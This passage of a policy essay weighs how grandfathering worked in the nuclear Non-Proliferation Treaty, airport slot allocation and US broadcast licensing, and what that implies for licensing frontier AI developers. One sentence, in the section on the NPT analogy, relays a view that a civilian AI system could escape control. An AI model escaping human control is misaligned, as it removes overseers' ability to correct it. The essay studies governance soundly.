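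It is harder to answer the narrower charge that the cutoff date rewarded states that had armed and gave nothing to states that could have armed but chose not to. India's delegate reminded the negotiators that some countries with large nuclear programs had wisely refrained from making weapons, and the Americans took the term "non-nuclear-weapon state" from his remark. The term described those countries more accurately, but they had the same obligations as other states without nuclear weapons. An AI license based on past training runs would have the same defect. A company that had delayed a large model because it was unsure of its safety could be treated as a new entrant, while a less careful rival became an incumbent.

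### What carries over to frontier AI

The comparison with AI is mostly inference, and the first difficulty is choosing the qualifying act. A nuclear test explosion is a distinct event that other countries can detect, and it proves that the weapon works. The number of computing operations used to train an AI model is recorded mainly by its developer, and crossing a threshold does not prove that the model can do anything dangerous. Alva Myrdal, Sweden's delegate in the 1960s, described making a bomb as a long ladder and asked on which rung a treaty should block it. For AI, the rungs would include assembling the chips, training the model and releasing it. Release is the easiest to observe, but using it as the qualifying act would leave out any developer that kept a strong model to itself.

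Writing in 2023, Robichaud is cautious about the analogy for a related reason. OpenAI's founders had just proposed "something like an IAEA for superintelligence efforts". He replies that the IAEA works because people understand which nuclear activities are dangerous and how to monitor them, and that no such consensus existed for AI. He adds that separating military from peaceful uses would not solve the problem, since a civilian system could also escape control. He sees computing power as a possible counterpart to enriched uranium, because inspectors can locate large clusters of chips. AI evaluation has improved since 2023, but governments still have no test of danger as clear as the presence of weapons-grade uranium.

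The treaty's incumbents are states, but the leading AI developers are companies, which merge, split and go bankrupt far more often. The list of five nuclear-weapon states has needed one decision about succession in nearly sixty years. If an AI treaty licensed states instead, the United States and China would be the obvious incumbents, but the number of companies under each national license could keep growing. The NPT likewise limits the number of nuclear-weapon states but not the number of weapons each may have. A government that wanted few frontier developers worldwide would also have to cap them within each licensed state.

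The AI frontier also moves. A bomb that worked in 1964 would still destroy a city, so China's test that year remains a reasonable sign that China is a nuclear power. But a company that led in AI on some past date may be far behind three years later, and a fixed list would protect it while shutting out better developers. A fixed computing threshold has a similar problem, because an amount that only a few companies can afford one year may be ordinary a few years later, and entrants would still be barred from using it.

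The greatest difference between nuclear weapons and frontier AI is civilian use. A country can have nuclear power without nuclear weapons, so most members of the NPT gave up something they had little commercial reason to want. With frontier AI, the model that worries a regulator is often the one customers pay for, so barring a country from developing it would shut that country out of part of a major industry. The excluded states would probably demand access to the incumbents' models at a fair price in return. This would resemble Article V, under which the states with nuclear explosives were to share the peaceful benefits with others. It would also invite India's objection that such a service leaves the customer dependent on a monopoly. That objection has some force, as foreign users of Anthropic's models learned from the export-control order of June 2026.

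### Proposals modeled on the treaty

The researcher Haydn Belfield has proposed the closest AI counterpart. In a 2025 paper on four institutions for governing frontier AI, he calls for an international agency that would certify how each state regulates its frontier developers. His Secure Chips Agreement, presented as an NPT for AI, would bar states without a certified system from importing advanced chips. Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024) similarly proposes that the United States and its allies regulate their own developers, share the benefits of AI, and prevent countries outside the group from undercutting its rules.

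Belfield borrows the treaty's exchange and its supplier controls, but not its cutoff date. A state would qualify by regulating well now, and a newcomer could do so at any time. In principle this avoids India's complaint, but the states that make or control the chips would have great influence over the standard, and they are also home to the leading developers. The scheme would treat entrants fairly only if the certifying agency were independent of those states.

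The United States has limited sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022 without such an exchange. Nuclear suppliers agreed on common guidelines and generally sold to buyers who accepted inspection. The United States sets its chip controls alone, by destination and end user, so a Chinese company cannot escape them by accepting safety inspections. The June 2026 order went further by applying export controls to models. Enriched uranium is hard to make and cannot be copied, whereas someone who steals a model's weights has the whole product.

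India's experience is a rough guide to what such controls can do. Decades of denied trade slowed its civilian nuclear industry, but India still built nuclear weapons. Chip controls may likewise delay a determined state by years without stopping it. They may also harm its ordinary uses of AI more than the dangerous ones, since a government can give its scarce chips to the project it cares about most.

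Other drafts would impose the same prohibitions on every state. In November 2025, Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a model agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would stop the development of superintelligence. It would limit the scale of training for all members, including the two leaders, and verify the limits by tracking chips. It would have no cutoff date dividing members into two classes, so no state could object that it had missed the deadline.

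The 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons is also a treaty of this kind, since it bans the weapons for all its members. Its first review conference closed with a joint declaration in December 2026, according to *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026), about six months after the NPT's conference failed to agree on anything. But no nuclear-armed state has joined it, and states with no arsenals can agree on abolition more easily than states that would have to give theirs up. An equal rule for AI would face the same difficulty with the United States and China, which would lose the most by accepting it.

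Even a ban that applies equally to all developers can slightly favor incumbents. Scher and colleagues would preserve access to current AI applications while stopping further advances. Companies that had already built the permitted models could keep selling them, and no entrant could train a better one to compete.

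## Airport slots and the rule of keeping what you use

An airport slot is permission to land or take off at a particular airport on a particular date and time. Busy airports renew their lists of slot holders twice a year, and an airline stays on the list by using its slots, whereas the Non-Proliferation Treaty fixed its list of incumbents once. Slots resemble capped AI licenses more closely than nuclear-weapon status does, because an official body issues them, their number is limited and a holder can lose them. Safety approval requires a separate operating license, and if an airline loses that license, its slots go back for reallocation.

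Most airports have room for every flight, so they don't use slots. Where demand far exceeds capacity, an independent coordinator decides which airlines may use the airport and when. The International Air Transport Association (IATA) counted 215 such airports in summer 2025. About 43% of the world's air passengers depart from one of them each year.

### Who gets the first slots

The *Worldwide Airport Slot Guidelines* (2020), published by IATA with associations of airports and coordinators, give the first slots at a newly full airport to the airlines already flying there. The coordinator compares each airline's planned schedule with the flights it operated in the previous equivalent season (last summer, for a coming summer) and awards slots on that basis. Airlines qualify by running a scheduled service, and the cutoff date is in the past. That date may still not prevent a rush as well as the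 treaty's date did, since an airline that expects congestion can add flights a year early to build a record.

A licensing law could copy two of the exceptions. An airline that refused official requests to adjust its schedule while the airport was busy but not yet full should not receive lasting rights to the times it insisted on. And if an airport needs slots for only one season, for example because of the Olympics, no airline earns lasting rights to them. A government that licensed AI developers as an emergency measure could likewise state that an emergency license gives no claim to a permanent one.

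### One summer season at a full airport

The airport first declares how many flights it can handle in each period. In September, the coordinator tells each airline which of last summer's slots it has kept, and the airlines then submit their requests for the coming summer. The coordinator returns these historic slots to every airline that wants them back unchanged. Slots that airlines gave up or lost go into a pool, along with any capacity the airport has added.

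Half the pool must go to new entrants, unless they ask for less than half. An airline counts as a new entrant if, with the slots it is requesting, it would hold fewer than seven at that airport on that day. Six slots allow three arrivals and three departures. If requests still conflict, the coordinator weighs factors such as competition, the environment and how long an airline has been waiting. Airlines and coordinators then meet at a conference to adjust and swap slots.

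Airlines hold slots in series of at least five, at about the same time on the same day of the week. An airline with a Monday morning series lasting 30 weeks must fly on at least 24 of those Mondays, or 80%, to keep the series for the next summer. Each day of the week is a separate series, so the airline can lose its Tuesday slots and keep its Monday slots. The coordinator records what each airline holds on January 31, and later cancellations count against the airline unless the cause was outside its control.

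This right has no end date. Under the guidelines, coordinators may not withdraw historic slots to make room for entrants, and they may confiscate slots only for proven, intentional misuse. If an airport's capacity falls, the coordinator is still supposed to honor historic slots. A cap on these terms is easy to raise but hard to lower. If an AI regulator licensed five developers on the same terms and later concluded that three was the safe number, it would have no ordinary way to reduce the number to three.

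### Why a pool of leftovers stays small

Suppose established airlines hold all 1,000 weekly series at an airport. Each year they lose or return 2% of them, chosen at random, and the airport adds no capacity. The pool is then 20 series, of which entrants receive 10. One daily return flight needs 14 series, seven for arrivals and seven for departures, so the entrants' combined share for the year would not be enough for one.

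Entrants keep their new slots on the same terms as everyone else, so they also lose 2% a year. After ten years, all the airlines that came in as entrants would together hold about 9% of the airport's slots, and it would take them 35 years to reach a quarter. Even these figures are too optimistic, because airlines keep their morning peak slots and return those at unpopular times.

Actual results have been worse than in the example. The CMA's *Advice for DfT on competition impacts of airport slot allocation* (2018), written by the UK's competition authority for the Department for Transport, cites an analysis reported in *The Economist* in which new entrants received only 0.4% of Heathrow's slots and 0.7% of those at Paris Charles de Gaulle during the period studied.

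### How concentrated the holdings are

British Airways and its sister airlines hold about half of Heathrow's slots. In the United States, United held 73% of the slots at Newark in 2015, when the Justice Department sued to stop it from acquiring more. Two years earlier, the department had objected that a merger of American and US Airways would put 69% of the slots at Reagan National, in Washington, under one company.

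The CMA concludes that the slot rules reinforce whatever market power an airline already has. Established airlines received their slots for free, while an entrant usually has to buy slots from a competitor, which may prefer using a slot badly to letting a rival have it. The rules are not the only cause of dominance, since airlines also build dominant hubs at airports without slots, as Delta has in Atlanta.

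The evidence for deliberate hoarding is mixed. Staff at the FTC, a US competition agency, examined airlines' slot use in 1990 and 1993 and found that the data did not support the theory that slot holders were exercising market power. Underuse can also have other causes. *Slot-Controlled Airports*, a 2012 report by GAO, Congress's auditor, found that Reagan National routinely ran below its limit of 67 takeoffs and landings an hour, mostly because new security restrictions had reduced private and other unscheduled flying. GAO's recommendations could have made it harder for airlines to keep underused slots, according to Aviation Week's *GAO Report Finds Fault With U.S. Airport Slot Control*.

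The CMA also criticizes the entrant reserve. An airline stops counting as an entrant once it holds a handful of daily slots, so the reserve favors many tiny operators over a few that could grow large enough to challenge the incumbent. Larger groups can later buy the small airlines along with their slots. To limit this, the guidelines bar an airline from transferring newly allocated slots until it has used them for two equivalent seasons, but after that the entrant may sell them.

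### What a free right sells for

Airlines pay nothing for a slot from the pool. They pay the airport for each landing, but the CMA says that at full airports with regulated charges this is usually less than the slot is worth. Resale prices are one measure of the difference. A daily pair of Heathrow slots, one for landing and one for takeoff, sold for about £4 million in 1998 and £10 million in 2004. In 2008 Continental Airlines paid $209 million for four pairs, or about £26 million each. Delta paid about £15 million a pair in 2013, and Oman Air reportedly paid $75 million for a single pair in 2016, including a prized early morning arrival.

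More recent evidence, from the High Court case *Gatwick v Secretary of State for Transport* (Johnson, 2026), valued one weekly Heathrow slot for one season at £812,000. A daily return flight all year needs 28 of these, 14 in summer and 14 in winter, worth about £22.7 million in total.

These sums are the rent from the cap, and the airlines that sell slots keep it. Trading moves some slots to airlines that value them more, and transfers at Heathrow grew from 42 in 2000 to 526 in 2012. But the CMA doubts that trading can fix the original allocation. A dominant airline may outbid a more efficient entrant because the slot also protects its existing profits. And when an airline sells a slot, the slot never reaches the pool, where an entrant might have received it for free.

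### Flights flown to keep a slot

The 80% rule is meant to stop airlines from holding slots they don't use, but it also gives them a reason to fly when they otherwise would not. Suppose an airline has flown 21 of the 24 flights it needs and expects to lose £30,000 on each of the remaining three. It can spend £90,000 to keep a slot worth £812,000. The CMA cites reports that airlines also use smaller planes than necessary to spread their passengers over more slots.

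It is unclear how often airlines fly nearly empty planes to keep their slots. Between 2019 and 2022, more than 5,000 flights to or from British airports carried no passengers, and 35,000 were less than a tenth full. Some of these planes were carrying cargo or moving to where the airline needed them. In the winter of 2021–22, Lufthansa estimated that it would have to operate 18,000 unnecessary flights to keep its slots, though it wanted a looser rule and so had an interest in a high number.

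Governments have responded by relaxing the rule when demand collapses. The EU suspended it early in the pandemic, and Britain later brought it back in stages, requiring airlines to use 50% of their slots in 2021–22 and 70% in 2022–23 before returning to 80%. In 2026 the British government relaxed it again because the conflict in the Middle East had raised fuel costs and lengthened routes. An airline may hand back up to 10% of its slots in each of the summer and winter seasons and still keep its claim to them the next year, if it gives passengers 14 days' notice of cancellations.

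The relief goes only to airlines that held the slots the year before or acquired them from another airline before a deadline. In a memorandum that Johnson quotes, the Department for Transport acknowledged that the relief would make it harder for other airlines to accumulate long-term rights and could reduce competition. Gatwick, which challenged the measure in court, objected that airlines could use it to drop their least profitable flights even without a fuel shortage. The minister, Keir Mather, told a committee of MPs that airlines would otherwise have to fly at a loss or risk losing valuable slots, according to Parallel Parliament's *Draft Airports Slot Allocation (Alleviation of Usage Requirements) Regulations 2026 Debate* (2026). Both sides have a point, but the relief lets incumbents keep their slots in bad years, when entrants would have had their best chance of getting them.

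### The American attempt to auction slots

The United States began limiting flights in 1968, when the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) adopted the High Density Rule. The rule covered LaGuardia, Kennedy and Newark around New York, Reagan National in Washington and O'Hare in Chicago (Consumer Reports, 2015). Committees of airlines divided up the slots by agreement. This worked while the government also decided who could fly each route, under certificates it had first given to existing airlines in 1938. Agreement became much harder after Congress deregulated the industry in 1978.

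In December 1985 the FAA issued the Buy/Sell Rule, which took effect the following spring. Airlines kept the slots they had held on December 16, 1985, and could sell or lease them. The FAA later noted that, under the rule, slots were explicitly not the airlines' property. The agency held back about 5% of slots for a lottery among airlines with few or none. Carriers that were left out complained that it had grandfathered the other 95%.

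Holdings then became more concentrated. GAO found that American and United's combined share of domestic airline slots at O'Hare rose from 66% in 1986 to 87% ten years later. Aviation Week's *GAO Recommends Slot Lotteries, Airport Grant Action To Promote Competition* reports that GAO called slots a key barrier to entry and suggested reallocating some by lottery. In 2000 Congress instead ordered the FAA to phase out the High Density Rule, partly because of its effect on competition. Airlines rushed to add flights at LaGuardia, delays rose sharply, and the FAA had to limit flights there again.

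In 2008 the Bush administration tried a compromise for the three New York airports. Airlines would have kept most of their slots on ten-year leases, and the FAA would have auctioned a small share over five years. Congress asked GAO whether this was legal. GAO answered on September 30, 2008, that no statute allowed the FAA to auction slots or keep the proceeds, according to *GAO Says FAA Lacks Authority to Auction Slots* from NATA, a trade association for aviation businesses.

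The FAA argued that slots were its property, which it could lease like any other. GAO replied that a slot is a regulatory permission, that the FAA's powers over property did not cover it, and that Congress had not authorized such a charge. The FAA issued its rules anyway in October. The airlines' trade association and the Port Authority, which runs the three airports, challenged the rules in court, and in December a federal appeals court suspended the auction about a month before it was due to begin. Congress then barred the agency from spending money on the auction. The FAA withdrew the rules in 2009, and the court never decided whether GAO was right.

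The plan failed for lack of legal authority, so its failure is not evidence of whether auctions work for slots. If Congress wanted a regulator to be able to auction AI licenses, the licensing law would need to authorize auctions explicitly. Waiting to add that power would be risky, because companies that already held licenses would have good reason to oppose it.

### The airlines' defense

Airlines buy aircraft that last for decades, and IATA (2024) argues that historic slots let them make such long-term investments. IATA also warns in *Slot rule reform* that changing the rules to strongly favor entrants would disturb the balance between access and stable schedules. Networks also depend on timing, since an airline that lost a few morning arrivals at its hub could lose the connecting traffic that fills its later departures. The CMA accepts that a large hub carrier could reasonably claim that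 such connections benefit passengers.

Reciprocity is also a problem. A flight from London to New York needs slots at both airports at compatible times, so the two coordinators need similar rules. If Britain took slots from American airlines to auction them, the United States could do the same to British airlines.

These are good arguments for rights that last several years and for common rules between countries, but weaker ones for rights that never end. An aircraft can move to another airport, and a ten-year lease would cover much of its useful life. Historic rights also do not guarantee that passengers keep a particular service, because the guidelines let an airline switch a slot from one route to another, such as from a regional flight to a more profitable long-haul one.

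### New rules and new runways

Attempts at reform in Europe have usually stalled. In 2011 the European Commission recommended auctioning new airport capacity, but the proposal failed, according to the CMA's *Why we're advocating the case for change in airline slots* (2019). The CMA added that defenders of the status quo are often better organized than advocates of change.

Britain kept the EU's 1993 slot regulation when it left the bloc, and the Department for Transport consulted on changes in *Airport slot reform* (2023). Travel Weekly reported that the CMA supported the proposals but cautioned that small changes "may not deliver the big gains" that wholesale reform could. The Civil Aviation Bill, before Parliament in June 2026, would let the Transport Secretary rewrite the slot rules. In *New laws set to modernise aviation and better protect passengers*, the UK government promised a wider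 review later in the year.

The review matters most for Heathrow. A third runway would allow at least 260,000 more flights a year, according to UK Aviation News' *Government advances Heathrow third runway plans with revised expansion policy* (2026), and the government expects a final planning decision in 2029. The CAA, Britain's aviation regulator, says the government plans to review how slots should be allocated after a major expansion in the region. The consultancy CEPA has developed four options for the government, at least one of which involves an auction.

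The existing reserve would work badly for so much new capacity. Half of 260,000 flights a year is about 356 slots a day. If each new entrant could hold at most six, it would take about 60 airlines to use them all. Few airlines would want so few slots at an expensive airport, and established airlines would get any that entrants did not request. The CMA therefore prefers an auction, which could still set aside slots for entrants or cap how many one airline may buy. It thinks the case for an auction is strongest for new capacity, because no airline has yet built a schedule around it.

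The worldwide guidelines are changing in the opposite direction. Under IATA's *Amendments to WASG edition 3*, a summer series will need at least seven slots instead of five from 2027. Airlines that need extra slots to comply will get priority for one season, which is a limited form of grandfathering.

### What a use requirement would measure for AI

No AI bill before Congress is known to require companies to use their licenses or lose them, so the lessons here are inferred from airports. The argument for such a rule is that a company could otherwise stop developing frontier AI and keep its license only to block a rival. Airports deal with this problem by counting flights. An AI regulator would have to choose what to count, and the obvious choices would encourage the wrong behavior.

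Training runs are the easiest use to count. Suppose a license allows ten large training runs a year and the holder must use 80% of that allowance to keep it. A company with good reasons for only five runs would have to start three more. Like near-empty flights, these runs would waste money and energy, but they could also produce more dangerous models and take up scarce evaluators' time. The company could try to make the extra runs harmless by repeating old work, but the regulator would then have to judge whether each run had a real purpose.

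Measuring use by releases would be worse, because a company that doubted the safety of a finished model would risk its license by holding it back. In Britain, the slot coordinator can excuse an airline for unused slots if a type of aircraft it relies on is grounded. An AI law could similarly count a safety pause as use if the regulator checked the reason. Without that check, a license holder with no plans to build anything could keep its license indefinitely by claiming a safety pause.

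Counting customers or revenue from licensed models would be a better test, since it would show whether a company still serves the public and wouldn't require it to train anything new. A company could inflate its customer count by giving its service away, and the measure would favor the largest developers, so the minimum would have to be low.

The penalty would also be harder to apply to AI licenses. A coordinator can take away an airline's Tuesday morning slot without grounding the airline, but taking away a company's only AI license would shut down its frontier business, and a regulator might never dare to do it. A regulator could more easily withdraw part of a license for a specific amount of computing power, but companies with such licenses would again have an incentive to use computing power just to keep them.

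A licensing law could avoid most of these problems by not renewing licenses simply because their holders used them. It could cancel a license if the holder neither developed nor offered a frontier model for, say, two years, and still require active holders to compete for their licenses again when they expired. The airport rule doesn't make airlines compete again for slots they use, so an airline that flies often enough can keep its slots indefinitely, even if another airline would use them better.

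## Broadcast licenses and renewal by default

Unlike airport slots, American broadcast licenses have always had an expiry date, and for most of the twentieth century anyone could apply to take over a station's license when its term ended. Yet established stations almost always kept their licenses, and in 1996 Congress abolished rival applications at renewal.

### The crowded airwaves of 1926

The Radio Act of 1912, which Congress wrote for ships and telegraph operators, required the Secretary of Commerce to license whoever applied. Regular broadcasting began in 1920, and two years later the country had 576 stations. Secretary Herbert Hoover kept order by assigning frequencies. Once the band filled up, he also refused new licenses, although a court had ruled in 1923 that he could not refuse them.

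After that, most entrants had to buy an existing station. The Chicago Federation of Labor applied for a free license instead, and in January 1926 Hoover's department answered that every frequency was taken. *The Rationality of U.S. Regulation of the Broadcast Spectrum* (Hazlett 1990) cites testimony to Congress that buying a station would have cost the union $250,000. In September 1926 AT&T sold its New York station, WEAF, to RCA for $1 million, of which $800,000 was for the frequency. Scarce licenses were therefore producing rent before Congress had decided who should have them.

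In April 1926 a federal court held in *United States v. Zenith Radio Corp.* that Hoover had no power over frequencies or hours either, and in July the acting attorney general agreed. Stations moved to whatever wavelength they liked, and more than 200 new ones went on the air. By early 1927 the country had 732 stations on 89 wavelengths. Of these, 129 were broadcasting between the authorized channels and interfering with stations on both sides.

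The *Chicago Tribune*'s station, WGN, sued a station that had moved too close to its frequency. In November 1926 an Illinois judge ruled for WGN because it had been there first and had spent money building an audience. Other courts could have extended this ruling into a general rule of ownership by first use. Congress quickly passed a resolution that made stations sign away any such claim, and in February 1927 it passed a new Radio Act. The act created the Federal Radio Commission, which was to grant licenses where they served the "public interest, convenience, or necessity". According to the Federal Judicial Center, the licenses could last up to three years.

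### Building on the stations already there

The commission gave a temporary permit to every station that held a license under the old law, rather than inviting everyone to apply afresh, and in June 1927 it issued 60-day licenses with new frequencies. In its first report the Federal Radio Commission (1927) acknowledged that interference would continue unless at least 400 stations closed. But it kept nearly all the existing stations, often by making several share a wavelength at different hours. Several hundred people had applied to build new stations, and Commissioner Henry Bellows said the only possible answer was that there was "no present hope for you".

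The commission also made it difficult to challenge an existing station by requiring anyone who wanted a better frequency to show which other station should give one up. In April 1927, the commission had already declined to widen the broadcast band, citing the inconvenience to listeners, whose sets could not receive the extra frequencies. Hazlett thinks this was a poor reason, because listeners who kept their old sets would have lost nothing if new stations had opened on new frequencies. The established stations had lobbied against a wider band, which would have reduced the value of their frequencies.

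A year later the commission tried to remove weak stations. It told 164 of about 700 stations to prove they deserved renewal, and it held the hearings over two weeks in July 1928. The Federal Radio Commission (1928) reported that 81 of them faced no adverse action and 62 lost their licenses. But 32 of the 62 had failed to defend themselves and four had given up their licenses voluntarily, so the commission closed only 26 that defended themselves, or fewer than 4% of all stations.

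The Federal Radio Commission (1929) then wrote down the principle it had been applying, which was that between two stations with otherwise equal claims, the one with the longer record of continuous service had the superior right. The commission denied that this made existing assignments permanent. Seniority counted for less as the difference between the stations' service grew, and it could give way to an applicant from a region that had too few stations.

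Congress had forced that last exception on the commission in 1928 because the South had few stations. Its Davis Amendment required an equal share of broadcasting for each of five zones. But in *Reading Broadcasting Co. v. Federal Radio Commission* (1931), a federal appeals court said that equalizing the zones did not justify "unnecessarily injuring stations already established".

### Who gained and who lost

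The two new networks, NBC and CBS, gained the most. In August 1928 the commission reserved 40 of the 90 channels for powerful stations, each with sole use of its frequency nationwide, at least at night, and assigned about 600 other stations to the remaining 50. McChesney (1991), in *An Almost Incredible Absurdity for a Democracy*, calculates that the networks' share of stations rose from 6.4% in 1927 to 30% in 1931. All but three of the 40 exclusive channels went to stations that a network owned or supplied with programs. After adjusting for power and hours, McChesney estimates that the networks accounted for nearly 70% of American broadcasting by 1931.

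The number of educational stations fell from 98 in 1927 (about 13% of all stations) to 43 in 1933 (about 7%). Nonprofit stations of all kinds fell from about 200 to fewer than 70, and by 1934 they accounted for 2% of airtime.

These stations were incumbents too, and some were among the oldest in the country. They lost because the commission gave priority only to stations with equal claims, and it did not consider theirs equal. It regarded commercial stations that sought a large audience as a general public service. It called stations run by churches, unions and other groups with a cause "propaganda stations", though it said it did not mean the term as an insult. It would not have licensed such stations on the best channels if it had been starting afresh, but it thought closing them would be unjust, so it gave them worse frequencies and fewer hours. Many then could not raise enough money to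 continue, and commercial rivals applied for the hours they had left.

An automatic license for "existing developers" could work the same way in AI. If the law guaranteed every incumbent some license but let the regulator decide how much computing power each could use, a university laboratory might keep its license but no longer be able to do anything important with it.

### A bargain or a safeguard

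Historians disagree about why Congress rejected ownership by first use in favor of licensing. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1959 that lawmakers mistakenly thought only a regulator could prevent interference, when property rights in frequencies would have done so. Hazlett replies that lawmakers understood property rights well, since stations were already buying and selling frequencies. In his account, the large broadcasters accepted a vague duty to serve the public in return for free frequencies and protection from entrants, and politicians gained influence over a powerful medium.

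Moss and Fein (2003), in *Radio Regulation Revisited*, accept that Coase misread the history but doubt that self-interest was the main motive. They quote many legislators who feared that a few companies would buy up the stations and control political debate. Representative Luther Johnson of Texas pointed out that a citizen who disliked the newspapers could start another one, but the number of stations was limited. Congress also barred foreigners from holding licenses. Incumbents writing the law for their own profit would hardly have asked for this, because it reduced the number of possible buyers and so the price of a station.

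Moss and Fein are persuasive about what legislators said they wanted, but two networks then dominated the air, which was close to what those legislators had feared. Hazlett's account fits the commission's behavior better, especially its refusal to widen the band. The two accounts are compatible, because Congress can pass a law for public-spirited reasons and leave its administration to officials who depend on the industry for advice. McChesney reports that three commissioners with close ties to commercial broadcasting worked out the 1928 reallocation in unpublicized sessions with broadcasters and engineers.

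Congress had a chance to correct the result in 1934, when Senators Robert Wagner and Henry Hatfield proposed setting aside 25% of channels for nonprofit stations. This was effectively a reserve for entrants, though many of its beneficiaries would have been displaced incumbents. The Senate rejected it by 42 votes to 23. Congress then moved the commission's powers to a new body, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), and kept the 1927 rules. Hazlett (2014), in *The Rationality of U.S. Regulation of the Broadcast Spectrum*, treats this as key evidence of what Congress had intended, since by then it had seen seven years of results. It is certainly evidence that Congress found those results acceptable, though by 1934 the networks were also much better placed to lobby than they had been in 1927.

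### The comparative hearing

When two applicants wanted the same frequency, the FCC chose between them in a trial-like comparative hearing. The Supreme Court made this hearing a right in *Ashbacker Radio Corp. v. FCC* (1945). The FCC had granted one of two conflicting applications and scheduled a hearing on the other, and the Court held that a hearing was meaningless once the frequency had been awarded.

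An examiner heard witnesses and recommended a winner, the FCC commissioners reviewed the recommendation, and losing applicants could go to court. In 1965 the FCC published its criteria. It wanted the best practicable service and the widest spread of media ownership, so it favored applicants who owned no other stations or newspapers and those whose owners would run the station themselves. It also considered program plans, and it gave applicants credit for their past record elsewhere only if that record was unusually good.

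These criteria put incumbents at risk when their licenses came up for renewal. A successful company usually owned several stations and hired professional managers, so a local group with no stations could beat it on both counts. For decades the FCC avoided the problem by renewing licenses almost automatically.

### How a renewal became hard to lose

The exception was Channel 5 in Boston. The FCC awarded the license in 1957 to WHDH, owned by the *Herald Traveler* newspaper. It later emerged that the newspaper's publisher had lunched privately with the FCC's chairman while the case was pending. The courts sent the case back, the FCC gave WHDH only a short license, and rivals applied when it expired. In January 1969 the FCC took the license from WHDH and gave it to Boston Broadcasters, a local group. The FCC treated WHDH's past programming as merely average, so the newspaper connection and the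 owners' small part in running the station decided the case.

The FCC said this was an unusual case, but other station owners were alarmed. Senator John Pastore introduced a bill under which the FCC could consider a challenger only after it had decided not to renew the incumbent's license. In January 1970, with the bill pending, the FCC adopted a similar rule in a policy statement. If a station showed that its programming had been "substantially attuned" to local needs and that it had no serious failings, the FCC would renew its license without comparing the station with the challenger.

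Citizens' groups sued, and in *Citizens Communications Center v. FCC* (1971) a federal appeals court struck the policy down. The court held that *Ashbacker* gave challengers a right to a full hearing, and that a hearing that considered only the incumbent's record did not meet that standard. But it added that superior past service should count heavily in an incumbent's favor, so the FCC could still favor incumbents through the weight it gave their records.

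The court reviewed this weighting in two cases about WESH, a television station in Daytona Beach, Florida, owned by Cowles Communications. The challenger, Central Florida Enterprises, was stronger on diversity of ownership and on the owners' role in management. Cowles had also moved its main studio without permission, and related companies had been involved in mail fraud. The FCC renewed the license anyway. In 1978 the court sent the decision back because the FCC had not explained how it had weighed the two sides. The FCC reconsidered, gave Cowles a renewal expectancy for its solid record, and chose Cowles again. The court accepted this decision in 1982.

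The judges complained that the FCC had never refused to renew a television license in an ordinary comparative challenge, and remarked that viewers might be baffled to learn that even the worst stations were considered too good to replace. They wrote that they were relying on the FCC's promise to use the renewal expectancy for the public's benefit rather than the incumbents'.

A station could still lose its license for misconduct. RKO General lost its Boston television station in the early 1980s because it had not been candid with the FCC about its parent company's wrongdoing. This check could remove an unfit license holder, but it did not help a better applicant replace a fit one.

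A renewal rate close to 100% does not prove that the incumbents were good. Suppose a station is worth $50 million and a challenge costs $1 million in legal fees. A challenge is then worthwhile only if it has at least a 2% chance of winning. If the FCC's record suggests that the chance is 1%, nobody with a serious plan applies, and the next round of renewals looks like unanimous approval. The remaining challengers may include people who want the incumbent to pay them to withdraw, though the FCC restricted such payments in 1989.

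In the Telecommunications Act of 1996, Congress settled the matter along the lines of Senator Pastore's bill. The FCC must renew a license if the station has served the public interest and has committed no serious violations or pattern of abuse. It may not consider whether another applicant would do better, and it may accept rival applications only after it has refused the incumbent. Nearly seventy years earlier, incumbents had priority only over equally good applicants. The act also allowed license terms of up to eight years for radio and television.

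### A second channel for every television station

The same act contains what is probably the purest case of grandfathering in American licensing. Broadcasters were about to move from analog to digital television, which needed new licenses on other frequencies. Congress told the FCC that, if it issued them, it should limit initial eligibility to companies that already held an analog television license or a permit to build a station. The cutoff date was the day the FCC issued the digital licenses. In April 1997 the FCC set aside a second channel, free of charge, for each of about 1,600 stations.

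Renewal expectancy at least protected something a station had already built. The digital rule gave incumbents a new right, the use of an extra channel, regardless of how well they had served the public.

FCC staff estimated in 1995 that the frequencies would bring between $11 billion and $70 billion at auction, or roughly $7 million to $44 million a station. Senator Bob Dole, then the majority leader, called the plan corporate welfare. The analog channels had also been free. Hazlett, using the economist Harry Levin's figures for 1975, estimates the lost rent at about $858 million a year in 1985 dollars. Nearly all of it came from 492 stations on the best frequencies, whose free licenses were worth an average of about $34 million each.

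Broadcasters had a serious argument for the rule. Households owned hundreds of millions of analog sets that could not receive a digital signal, and no one would buy a digital set until there were digital broadcasts to watch. Stations therefore had to broadcast in both formats for some years, which required two channels. They also had to pay for new equipment without gaining viewers to cover the cost. A newcomer with a digital license would have had no analog viewers to move to digital. Congress also intended the stations to return one channel by the end of 2006.

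The move from analog to digital television justifies lending each station a second channel, but it is a weaker reason for charging nothing and letting the station keep the better technology permanently. A digital channel can carry several programs where an analog one carried only one. The deadline for the switch also slipped, because the law let stations wait until 85% of households in their area could receive digital signals. The switch came in June 2009, twelve years after stations were awarded the second channels. A 2008 auction of many of the returned frequencies, mostly to mobile phone companies, raised about $19 billion.

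No AI bill contains such a clause, but the situation could easily arise if a new kind of AI system needed a new kind of license. Current license holders would argue that only they could move their customers to the new system safely. The television case suggests that such a transitional right should last for a fixed period, with no exception that holders can prolong by moving slowly.

### Who owned the stations sixty years later

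Because the government awarded licenses once and then renewed them, the first awards influenced who owned stations long afterward. The advantage also passed from one technology to the next. Hazlett notes that the major radio networks won the best television assignments, and the television licensees then received the digital channels.

The government awarded the early licenses during legal segregation, when Black applicants had little chance of getting a license or a bank loan. In *Metro Broadcasting v. FCC* (1990), the Supreme Court recorded that in 1971 members of racial minorities owned 10 of about 7,500 radio stations and none of more than 1,000 television stations. They owned less than 1% of all stations in 1978 and 2.1% of more than 11,000 in 1986. Minorities made up at least a fifth of the population in those years. The Court added that the figures understated the gap, because latecomers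 could often get only the less valuable stations with small audiences.

Renewal by default was not the only barrier to minority ownership. Minority buyers also had trouble raising money, and would have had the same trouble at an auction. But because licenses were rarely reopened, newcomers could enter only by buying a station or applying for one of the few unused frequencies. The FCC responded in 1978 by giving minority owners credit in comparative hearings for new licenses and by letting stations in legal trouble sell to them at a discount. The Supreme Court upheld both policies by five votes to four, but in 1995 it adopted a stricter test for federal racial preferences, which put both policies in doubt. If a legislature fixes the list of license holders first and tries to broaden it later, court rulings in the meantime may have narrowed its options.

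### The defense of renewal expectancy

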